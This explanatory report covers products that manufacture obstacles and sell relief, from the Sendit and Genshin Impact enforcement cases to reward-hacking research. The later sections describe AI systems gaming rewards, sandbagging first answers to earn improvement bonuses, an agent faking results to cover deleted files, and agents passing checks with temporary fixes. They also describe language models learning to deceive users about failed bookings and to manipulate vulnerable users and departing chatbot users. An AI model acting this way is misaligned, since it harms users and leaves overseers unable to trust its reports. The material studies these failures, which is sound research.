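The complaint describes a test of whether the messages were real. In November 2023, a Sendit user shared a prompt in a way that no real person saw, but still received replies. One complimented the user's smile, another asked for the user's name and occupation, and a third began "Would it be crazy if I missed you". The user then bought the Diamond Membership and received the same hint for all three, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone.

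An ordinary user cannot tell whether a reply came from a friend or from the company. Hiding the prompt from everyone rules out friends, so a single reply shows that something is wrong, provided the link did not leak. This method needs no statistics, whereas a game player would have to record thousands of matches to detect a small change in her chance of winning.

The test does not show how many fake messages other users received, or whether the company sent more of them to people who seemed likely to pay. It is also weak evidence of motive. The department alleges that Iconic Hearts wanted both to sell memberships and to keep people using the app, and the company's internal name for the fakes was "engagement posts". The company might have sent some fakes to bring users back even if it had nothing to sell, so the no-sale comparison could be inconclusive. This uncertainty matters little in court,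 because pretending that a friend sent the message is deceptive for either purpose.

A prompt that nobody can see should get no honest replies, so any reply is suspicious. An investigator cannot use this kind of test on a real obstacle such as a puzzle level, because an honest designer might make it easy or hard.

### People chose the messages

The complaint alleges that Iconic Hearts chose fake messages from its list and sent them, not that an algorithm learned to send them. It also alleges that the company experimented with the wording of the buttons that led to a purchase.

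A bandit algorithm could have improved on this. Suppose one fake message persuades 1 in 1,000 readers to subscribe and another persuades 1.1 in 1,000. If each went out 1.6 million times, software would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An algorithm rewarded for subscriptions could then send the more effective one more often. If messages that frightened teenagers sold more memberships, it would send more of those, without any information about what the words meant.

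Using such software would not excuse the company, because a practice can be deceptive under the FTC Act even if no one intended to deceive. In the Sendit case, the department wants civil penalties for alleged violations of rules on children's privacy and online subscriptions, so it must show that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unlawful. It points to users' complaints, Apple's warning and the founder's own role. There might be less evidence of this kind against a company whose software had found the strategy by itself, at least until customers started complaining.

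### Where the Sendit case stands

The FTC voted 3–0 to refer the case to the Department of Justice, which filed it in a federal court in California on September 29, 2025. The complaint has four counts:

1. Iconic Hearts collected personal information from children under 13 without telling their parents or getting their consent.
2. It misrepresented who sent the messages and what the membership provided.
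3. It unfairly used fake messages to trick children and teenagers into buying subscriptions.
4. It failed to disclose the terms of the subscription clearly and to get informed consent before charging.

In February 2026, the company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the FTC had copied allegations from an earlier case against a similar app, NGL, according to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026). It also said the complaint gave no facts showing that Sendit sent fabricated messages to children under 13 to sell subscriptions, or that it knew it was collecting their data. On the second point, the complaint states that more than 116,000 users reported being under 13 in 2022.

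The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) records that the judge refused to dismiss the case on April 13 and that the company filed its answer on May 7. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge asks only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true. To win at trial, the government would have to show that the allegations are more likely true than not, as the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Complaint Against Social Media Company Iconic Hearts Holdings Inc* explains. The FTC's report, which covers events through June, lists no settlement or judgment.

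### Earlier cases of an invented need

The FTC had already pursued several companies for faking a need and charging to meet it. The closest to Sendit was NGL, which also collected anonymous messages for teenagers, allegedly sent them fakes and sold a subscription that promised to reveal the senders. NGL and its founders settled for $5 million in July 2024, according to Malwarebytes. In 2019 the FTC sued the dating company Match over emails telling non-subscribers that someone was interested in them, when Match had already flagged the sender's account as probably fraudulent. People had to subscribe to read the message. A judge dismissed those claims in 2022 because federal law largely protects websites from liability for what other people post, and Match settled the remaining claims for $14 million in 2025. Also in 2019, Office Depot and its software supplier Support.com paid a combined $35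 million over a free computer check that stores used to sell repairs. The program asked customers about problems such as slow running and reported signs of malware if they answered yes to any question, whatever its scan had found.

The Match case shows why it matters who wrote the message. Match allegedly profited from fake messages written by other people, while the government accuses Iconic Hearts of sending its own. Office Depot's program also failed a test much like the one in the Sendit complaint. Reporters from the Seattle television station KIRO took brand-new computers to Office Depot stores, and staff told them some showed symptoms of malware.

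In all these cases the company allegedly misled people about whether they had anything to pay for. The FTC did not need to show how strong the need would have been if the company had nothing to sell, because an honest company would not have reported the admirer or the infection at all.

### Genshin Impact and the price of a hero

The obstacle in Genshin Impact is real. The game is free, but the FTC told businesses that players "can't get far" without a team of heroes. The most powerful, called five-star heroes, generally come from loot boxes. The FTC objected to how the developer, Cognosphere, which trades as HoYoverse, sold the boxes, especially to children and teenagers. It did not accuse the company of making the game harder in order to sell more of them.

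Part of the case concerned the odds. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how a player had to find them. The game advertised "Increased Drop Rates!" for a limited-time featured hero. A "Details" button led to a picture of the hero beside the figure 50 percent. A second "Details" button led to the information that each box had a 0.6 percent chance of containing any five-star hero. Further down, the game explained that the first five-star hero a player won had a 50 percent chance of being the featured one. Each box therefore had a 0.3 percent chance of containing the featured hero.

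Working out the price also took several steps. A player bought Genesis Crystals with dollars, exchanged each crystal for one Primogem, and exchanged 160 Primogems for a token that opened one box. A box cost between $2.42 and $2.67, depending on how many crystals she bought at a time.

At odds of 0.3 percent and without a guarantee, a player would need 333 boxes on average to get the featured hero, which would cost more than $800. The game guarantees the hero within 180 boxes, but reaching that limit costs about $435 to $480. The FTC alleged that some children had spent hundreds or even thousands of dollars.

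In January 2025, HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million and accept an order that requires it to:

- get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16;
- let players buy boxes directly with real money wherever it sells them for virtual currency;
- disclose the odds and exchange rates, and not misrepresent odds, prices or features;
- comply with children's privacy rules and delete data it had collected from children under 13 unless their parents consent to its keeping them.

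None of these terms limits how difficult the game can be, how much stronger a five-star hero is or how rarely one appears. An adult can still face the same obstacle and pay the same amount to overcome it, though with better information about what she is buying. The terms on odds and prices would not stop software from setting the difficulty for each player in order to sell boxes.

### Ferguson's dissent

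All five commissioners voted to refer the case, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from three of its five counts, which concerned the cost of the boxes and whether the currency and marketing were unfair to young people. Both supported the other two counts, on children's privacy and misleading odds.

Ferguson argued that only two of the currency exchanges were not one to one, and that the remaining arithmetic was no harder than comparing jars of peanut butter of different sizes. In his view, the claim that these prices misled people "infantilizes the American consumer beyond recognition."

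Ferguson then applied the unfairness test to the children's spending. He argued that even if a large bill was a substantial injury, a child could run one up only through repeated purchases at prominently displayed prices, and parents could avoid it by withholding their credit card or using the phone's controls.

The last count accused the company of unfairly marketing loot boxes to children and teenagers. Ferguson could not tell whether it rested on the earlier deception, which would make it redundant, or on how tempting the boxes were. Ferguson wrote that no precedent made marketing unlawful for being "too enticing". Apart from the merits, Ferguson objected to bringing new legal theories in the last days of the Biden administration.

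In his dissent, Ferguson did not rule out a future case. He disliked loot boxes, compared them to virtual slot machines and accepted that targeting children with certain addictive activities might be unfair. But the FTC would need strong evidence on every part of the unfairness test, and Ferguson thought the agency had not gathered it.

Ferguson's argument about parents is persuasive only if parents understand what their children are buying. In the study by Hall and colleagues, parents were worse than other adults at recognising loot box receipts. The argument is also weaker when the company hides something important. In the Sendit complaint, the Department of Justice argues that neither young users nor the parents whose cards were used could reasonably have avoided the charges, because they did not know the messages were fake.

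Ferguson was the FTC's chairman by the time it voted 3–0 on Sendit. Under him, the agency was therefore still willing to bring an unfairness claim on behalf of young people when it could point to a lie. It had settled the broader claim against Genshin Impact without a trial, so no court decided whether Ferguson or the majority was right.

### Would a true obstacle break American law?

The cases against Sendit and Genshin Impact involved alleged fakes and confusing odds, so they don't show what would happen to a company that told no lies. Suppose a company's game makes likely buyers wait six hours instead of the one hour it would otherwise have chosen. The game shows each player an accurate countdown and sells a $2 skip that works as described. The company doesn't disclose how the game sets the wait.

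The FTC would first have to show substantial injury. In the earlier invented example of the no-sale comparison, 4 percent of players bought a skip when the wait was one hour and 10 percent when it was six. Among a million players, the company would sell 60,000 more skips with the longer wait, bringing in an extra $120,000. This is a better estimate of the injury than the game's total sales, because 40,000 people would have paid anyway. Small losses to many people count, so a large enough game could meet this part of the test. The company would reply that all buyers got what they paid for. People who waited the extra five hours would have a weaker claim because they lost no money.

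The company's best defence is that players could avoid the loss. Each player knew how long she would have to wait and what the skip cost, and could have closed the game. A Sendit user, by contrast, could not judge whether to pay to learn a friend's name, because she didn't know that no friend had written the message.

The FTC could answer that the player did not know her behaviour affected the wait. If software shortens the wait for people who refuse to pay, she could avoid the charge by refusing for a few days, but she is unlikely to try this if she thinks the wait is the same for everybody. The argument would be stronger against software like the Monetization Agent, which makes levels harder without displaying anything like a countdown. It would be weaker if the game told players that their behaviour affects their waits.

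If the company argued that its sales keep the game free, the FTC could ask what the longer wait adds, not what the whole game is worth. In the example, when the wait is lengthened, buyers pay another 12 cents per player, but the company's income rises by only 5 cents per player because fewer people return and see advertisements. Even if the company spent all the extra income improving the game, players as a group might still lose. Other games might do better on this part of the test, for instance if charging likely buyers more let everyone else wait less.

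An unfairness claim against a visible, accurately described wait would therefore probably fail, mainly because players can see the wait and stop playing. The claim would be stronger if the company hid the wait or aimed it at children. If the company misstated how it set the waits, the FTC could also bring a deception claim, which would be easier to prove.

Evidence would be another problem. Sendit's alleged fake messages were exposed by one post that no one had seen, but nobody could tell from one six-hour wait that it would have lasted an hour if the company weren't selling a way to skip it. The FTC would probably need the company's records, which it has the legal power to demand.

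A Pennsylvania case may come closer to these questions. *Pennsylvania sues Snap over Snapchat's teen age rating* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state sued Snapchat's owner in August, relying on an account that an investigator opened as a 13-year-old. The state alleges that a feature called the Friend Solar System is manipulative. The feature, which Snapchat has offered to paying subscribers, shows them how they rank among a friend's closest contacts. Unlike Sendit's alleged fakes, this information is about a real friend. If the ranking is accurate, a teenager who worries about it is paying for information she really lacks. The case also concerns the app's age rating, however, and could be decided on that issue.

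### Subscriptions are the main target

Most comparable federal enforcement in 2026 has been about subscription terms. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to clearly disclose the important terms, get informed consent before charging and offer a simple way to cancel. The law applies even if the subscription removes a real obstacle, so it would cover a game that sold unlimited skips through an automatically renewing monthly subscription.

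The cases recorded in the FTC's litigation report include:

| Company | Allegation | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JustAnswer, a question-and-answer service | A small one-time fee that in fact came with larger charges | FTC sued in January; company asked for dismissal in March |
| Adobe | A hidden fee for leaving early, and difficult cancellation | Agreed final order in April |
| Uber | Subscribing people without proper consent, and difficult cancellation | Judge allowed nearly all the claims to proceed in April |
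| Shutterstock | Misleading free trials and difficult cancellation | Agreed order in May |

In June the FTC also won a court order freezing Genesis Tech, a network of 15 firms behind apps such as Nebula and MadMuscles. *FTC freezes sprawling subscription enterprise built on Cyprus and Delaware shells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a case about deceptive subscriptions.

Several of these companies allegedly put obstacles in the way of people who wanted to leave. The largest such case ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime membership. The obstacle in that case was to cancelling, and Amazon did not sell a way past it. A difficult cancellation process makes money when people fail to cancel, so it differs from an obstacle that a company charges people to remove.

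Companies that sell relief by subscription must still follow these rules. But a company could satisfy all of them with an honest price, a clear renewal notice and a one-click cancellation button while still making the free version worse for likely buyers.

### How European law treats the same obstacle

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative AI systems that meet every part of a demanding test. The table applies the test to the game that lengthens waits for likely buyers.

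| What the ban requires | How the game compares |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Probably met by a learning algorithm, but not by staff who compare two waiting times by hand |
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, because players see the wait but not the reason for its length |
| A serious reduction in someone's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, because she knows the wait and the price |
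| A decision she would not otherwise have made | Met for players who would not have bought a skip after one hour |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely from one $2 skip, more plausible for someone who spends compulsively |

The requirement of a decision the person would not otherwise have made resembles the no-sale comparison, but it concerns what the player, rather than the software, would have done. An investigator could use the same experiment for both if she also measured how many people still bought a skip after she retrained the system.

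The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so it may apply to software that found the technique by itself, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude it. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training without its developer intending it. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, so a company that openly explained how it set the waits would have a better defence.

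A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. It could cover software that learned to create obstacles for children or for people in financial trouble. The ban does not name gambling problems, even though they may be what makes a player profitable. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

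Older consumer law may be easier to use against a game, because it requires neither an AI system nor significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence". A trader exerts undue influence by using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A company that controls both the countdown and months of a player's progress arguably has that kind of power. The authority would still have to show that the pressure was likely to make an average consumer buy something they would not otherwise have bought. If the practice targets a particular group, the test uses an average member of that group.

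European law also requires online sellers to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. In the example, everyone pays $2 and only the wait differs, so the company could say it has not personalised the price. But a player who must pay $2 to skip a six-hour wait is in a different position from one who pays $2 to skip a one-hour wait. Pandora's researchers treated advertising similarly, as an implicit price that could vary between listeners.

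The EU has been more specific about virtual currencies. In March 2025 its network of national consumer authorities published principles for games, alongside an action against the Swedish company behind the horse-riding game Star Stable. The authorities want games to show prices in real money, avoid exchanges that hide the cost and stop making players buy more currency than they need. The principles interpret existing law and are close to the terms HoYoverse accepted in the United States. Unlike Ferguson, the authorities think consumers should not have to do the arithmetic. The principles cover how a game sells things, but not how hard or slow it is.

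A planned Digital Fairness Act could go further. In a 2025 public consultation on it, the Commission asked about manipulative interfaces, addictive design, unfair personalisation and game features such as loot boxes and virtual currencies. A rule on unfair personalisation could cover the lengthened wait if it applied to the quality of a service as well as to advertising and prices. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text before companies had to comply.

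## Reward hacking: agents that undo progress to be paid for restoring it

A learning system can undo its own progress to earn more reward, even when nobody is selling anything. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to reach a goal, but it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. In their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle was rewarded for heading towards the goal and not penalised for turning back, so each lap earned a reward. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

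Designers add bonuses like this because a learner that earns nothing until it reaches the goal may wander for a long time before getting there. Klassen gives a simpler version of the problem, in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions. It loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for a final move from the last position to the goal, so a direct ride from the first position earns 97. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row, which raises the total for a direct ride to 106. But moving forward and back now earns one bonus of 3 and loses 2 for the two moves, a net gain of 1. The bicycle can repeat this without limit, so it always earns more by going back and forth once more before finishing.

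### A bonus that cannot be farmed

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. Their remedy has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here *s* is the state before an action and *s*′ is the state after it. The potential, Φ, is a number the designer assigns to each state to show how good it is. γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential.

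In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still adds 3, but moving back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as before the designer added any bonus.

The same thing happens on longer and more complicated routes. If an agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₜ, its discounted bonuses add up to

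[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and the agent carries on forever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can make that term zero by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the bonuses total −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's score changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. When γ is 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

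Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus may lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

Designers still use other forms, with mixed results. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that rewarding each milestone only once stops an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but can still change which route it prefers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned increasing bonuses for good working habits while its answers got worse. The proposed fix is to give those bonuses only when the answer is correct. *Tev* (2026) uses differences in potential to train agents on long tasks, but deliberately departs from the theorem so that a failed attempt that got halfway scores higher than one that made no progress, while any successful attempt still outscores any failed one.

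### Spoiling and restoring

In the smallest version of the problem, a product either works for the user or is spoiled, and the software can switch it between these two states. Let Φ be 1 when the product works and 0 when it is spoiled, and let γ = 1.

| What the software does | Reward for restoring only | Reward equal to the change in Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils the user's state | 0 | −1 |
| Restores it | +1 | +1 |
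| Completes one loop | +1 | 0 |
| Completes 100 loops | +100 | 0 |

Without a penalty for spoiling, the software gains a reward of 1 from every loop and can keep raising its total by repeating it. The penalty has to match the reward for restoring progress. A penalty of 1 reduces the gain per loop to zero, but a penalty of 0.5 would still leave a gain of 0.5.

With discounting, an agent still gains nothing by spoiling the product and then restoring it. If γ is 0.9, spoiling it earns −1 and restoring it one step later earns 0.9, discounted to 0.81, for a total of −0.19. Leaving the product alone for two steps earns −0.1 and then a discounted −0.09, which is the same total.

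A game that interrupts play and sells an end to the wait for $1 resembles the middle column if its software is rewarded only for sales. In practice, the interruptions also lose the company some money, because some players leave. Suppose each loop has a 3 percent chance of driving away a player who would have brought in another $20. The expected loss is 60 cents, so a loop that ends in a sale still earns 40 cents. The chance would have to exceed 5 percent before the loop lost money. This cost reflects the company's lost income, not the harm to players, so it leaves out players who are miserable but stay.

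The potential form lowers the software's score for every move into the spoiled state, so anyone correcting the software does not have to work out whether it caused the move. Faults the software could not have prevented lower its score equally under every policy, so they do not change which policy is best.

A repairer who earned a dollar for every repair and paid back a dollar for every breakdown would make nothing, so a business paid this way would also need a flat fee. But a company can bill its customers under a different rule from the one it uses to train its software.

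### Who has a reason to fix it

Reward hacking usually frustrates the designer. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace much of it to a gap between what designers want and the objective they write down. They imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cupboards. Its owner will eventually find them and have good reason to change the objective.

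A company whose software lengthens users' waits and then sells them the option to skip may have got exactly what it asked for, since its objective was revenue and revenue rose. Users pay to skip the longer waits but cannot change that objective.

The company has a reason to fix short-sighted software if it hurts long-term income. But the fix would set the wait at the length that earns the company the most over time, which may be much longer than the wait it would choose if it had no skip to sell.

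In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) compare this kind of strategy to that of a bar owner who gives away heavily salted snacks so that customers buy more drinks. In one thought experiment, a social network's algorithm keeps a student awake with carefully chosen posts and then shows the student advertisements for energy drinks. In another, it encourages a group of friends to leave someone out, because lonely people are more likely to join a dating site. Albanie and colleagues argue that an algorithm could develop such strategies without the network's operator intending it, and that regulators should pay particular attention to this type of software.

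Ng and colleagues' remedy therefore depends on who chooses Φ. If the company bases Φ on expected revenue, Φ is high when a frustrated player is about to buy, so the software earns a bonus for frustrating her. Someone has to define Φ by how well things are going for the user and insist that the company use it. That could be a regulator, an outside auditor or an internal team with enough authority.

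The user's loss is also hard to measure. Waiting time is easy to count, but people differ in how much they mind it. The estimate for Pandora's listeners, for example, missed harm to people who kept listening out of habit.

### Short-sighted systems that learned to invest

A company could try to avoid the problem by designing its software to maximize only immediate reward, which should remove the incentive to undo a user's progress now to make a sale later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that the way a system is trained can defeat this safeguard even if the reward stays the same.

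Krueger and colleagues studied systems that raise their scores by changing the people or data they deal with. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they built two very simple tests to see when a learner starts to act on it.

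One test is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and takes a full point off the next round's. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent was supposed to maximise only its present reward and defect every time. The test was designed to detect agents that cooperated instead, giving up reward now to improve their position later.

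Agents trained with a standard method almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. Many agents now cooperated. Each was still short-sighted, but those that happened to cooperate were often benefiting from having cooperated earlier, so selection favoured them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

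The other test asked a system to predict two random numbers, each zero on average. Guessing zero for both was best for any single step, but a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. The results were similar.

Even without selection, agents trained with Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs of the game. An agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so it can end up estimating that cooperating is about as good as defecting.

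A games company that tests several versions of its software and keeps the one with the highest monthly revenue is also selecting among learning algorithms. Each version might be a bandit algorithm that optimizes only for the next hour's reward. The company could still keep a version that happens to wear players down in the first week and sell them relief in the third. An engineer who checked only the algorithm's reward would miss this, because that reward doesn't include later sales.

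Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that whatever it invests benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some runs with ten learners and very frequent selection.

Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing people a type of article made them more interested in it, and people who liked what they saw came back more often. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Some change was inevitable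 because the researchers built it into the simulation. The experiment shows that the training method can speed up this change, but it doesn't show that real news services lose readers this way.

### Finding the 2 percent

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the replies, except in one group of settings, where GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did the rating. The researchers then trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process several times. Altogether they used about 128,000 opening prompts in 28 settings, which fell into four groups:

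| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist that she is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Encourage her |
| A user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of her sight | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk her out of the trip |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
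| A user asks a political question that reveals her views | Agree strongly, however extreme she is |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user was open to manipulation, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users of whom only some rewarded harmful encouragement. They gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and the others backgrounds suggesting independence.

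Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. It did so even when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible. A model that misbehaved with every vulnerable user and nobody else would still behave well in 98 percent of its conversations.

The Monetization Agent's designers designed the agent to look for types of player. Williams and colleagues' model learned to identify vulnerable users without being instructed to, because treating them differently earned more approval.

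The researchers tried two kinds of fix. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data, which had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general question about whether the reply was harmful;
- the same question with a written set of principles;
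- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed;
- the general question again, but with the rejected replies kept as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Users will probably discover a missing ticket, but they may never realise that the model talked them out of a trip because its booking tool had failed. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed.

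Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't make the model's behaviour in the therapy setting much safer, so a company could see better scores and wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

These results all come from simulated users, and real people may be harder to please. In the advice setting, the simulated user always had a good experience after taking the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They also found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result does not depend on one model. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether a model would learn slower forms of manipulation.

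### Faults that a system makes itself

Neither experiment rewarded a system for repairing damage it had caused. The clearest recent example of such a reward comes from *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2026 study that trained a model to find parts of objects in pictures. The model gives a first answer, reconsiders and gives a final one. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well each answer overlaps with the correct area, and the model earns a bonus for improving on its first answer.

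*Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the bonus was based only on comparing the final answer with the model's own first answer, the scores of the first answers collapsed towards zero. The model had learned to give bad first answers, which left it more room to improve.

The researchers prevented this by rewarding the first answer separately and giving the bonus only when the final answer beat both the first answer and an outside system. To see why both parts matter, suppose the final answer scores 0.8, the outside system scores 0.6, and the reward for the first answer counts as much as the bonus.

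| First answer | First answer plus bonus, without the outside system | First answer plus bonus, with the outside system |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, scoring 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Deliberately poor, scoring 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

Without the outside system, the model loses no reward by starting poorly, and it gains reward if the bonus counts for even slightly more than the first answer. The outside system sets a standard that the model cannot lower. Similarly, the no-sale comparison measures the relief a product provides against the obstacle the user would otherwise have faced, not the one the seller created.

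A bonus for improvement does not always lead a model to undo progress, even when the model would gain by doing so. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model that answered each question twice. Its reward was the sum of both scores plus α times the improvement, and the researchers recommend an α above 1. If α is 2 and each correct answer scores 1, two correct answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 3. The model therefore had a reason to get the first answer wrong.

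The model did not appear to worsen its first answers to earn the bonus. On a set of mathematics problems, its first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60 percent, and a version trained without the bonus also reached 60 percent. On a programming test, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of two problems out of 164. The training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which may have kept it from learning to give worse first answers.

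There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a commercial AI product that caused a fault and then took credit or money for the repair. Several reports from software research come close. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) concerns agents that rewrite programs to run faster on graphics chips and are scored on how much they outperform a reference version. An agent could raise its score by slowing the reference version down. The researchers added a safeguard against this but do not describe an agent that did it. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, replaced them with empty stand-ins and wrote the results by hand. The agent was covering up a mistake rather than creating one for profit, and it scored zero.

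Agents could also get repeat business by making poor repairs. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty computer systems, reports that some agents deliberately applied a temporary recovery, rather than a lasting fix, to pass the checks. The agents had not caused the original faults and earned nothing extra if the faults came back.

Models also damage working code during attempted repairs. Pipeline Mag's *The Repair Loop Has No Brakes* (2026), an AI-generated article and so a weak source, describes a September study in which models reported bugs in code that had none, then broke the code by "repairing" it. In one configuration, the damage rate was 42.4 percent and the repair rate 4.1 percent. Nothing in the article suggests that the models gained from the damage, but a company that charged per attempt would be paid for the attempt that broke the code and again when the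 customer asked for another.

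## Chatbots, learning apps and metered AI agents

Companies that sell AI products often limit what people can do and charge them to do more. The following studies, complaints and company accounts show companies selling relief from obstacles that their own software controls. None shows that an AI product has learned to create obstacles and sell their removal.

| Product | Obstacle | Paid relief | Does one learning system control the obstacle and gain from the sale? |
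|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Message limits, blurred pictures, locked "memories" | Subscriptions and extra messages | Possible, because a language model writes the replies, but not shown |
| Duolingo | A limited supply of "energy" for lessons | Refills and subscriptions | Not established |
| Assistants and coding agents | Usage limits, slow or faulty work | Higher limits, or more work at the usual price | Possible, but not shown |

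### What companion chatbots reply to a goodbye

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or romantic partner. Users often say goodbye to it, so the software can detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 12 to 23 percent of the conversations in three sets of real chatbot data. Among the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

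The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
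| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37 percent excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the figure to 31 percent. The abstract also refers to "1,200 real farewells", although the study tested real apps without real users.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted that the user would miss something, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

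Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. That fits the idea that revenue encourages manipulation, but one app is not enough to separate the effect of its business model from that of its focus on wellbeing. Some apps let users write their own characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random, so a clingy reply might come from a character written to be clingy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

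### Which replies keep people talking

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could either leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

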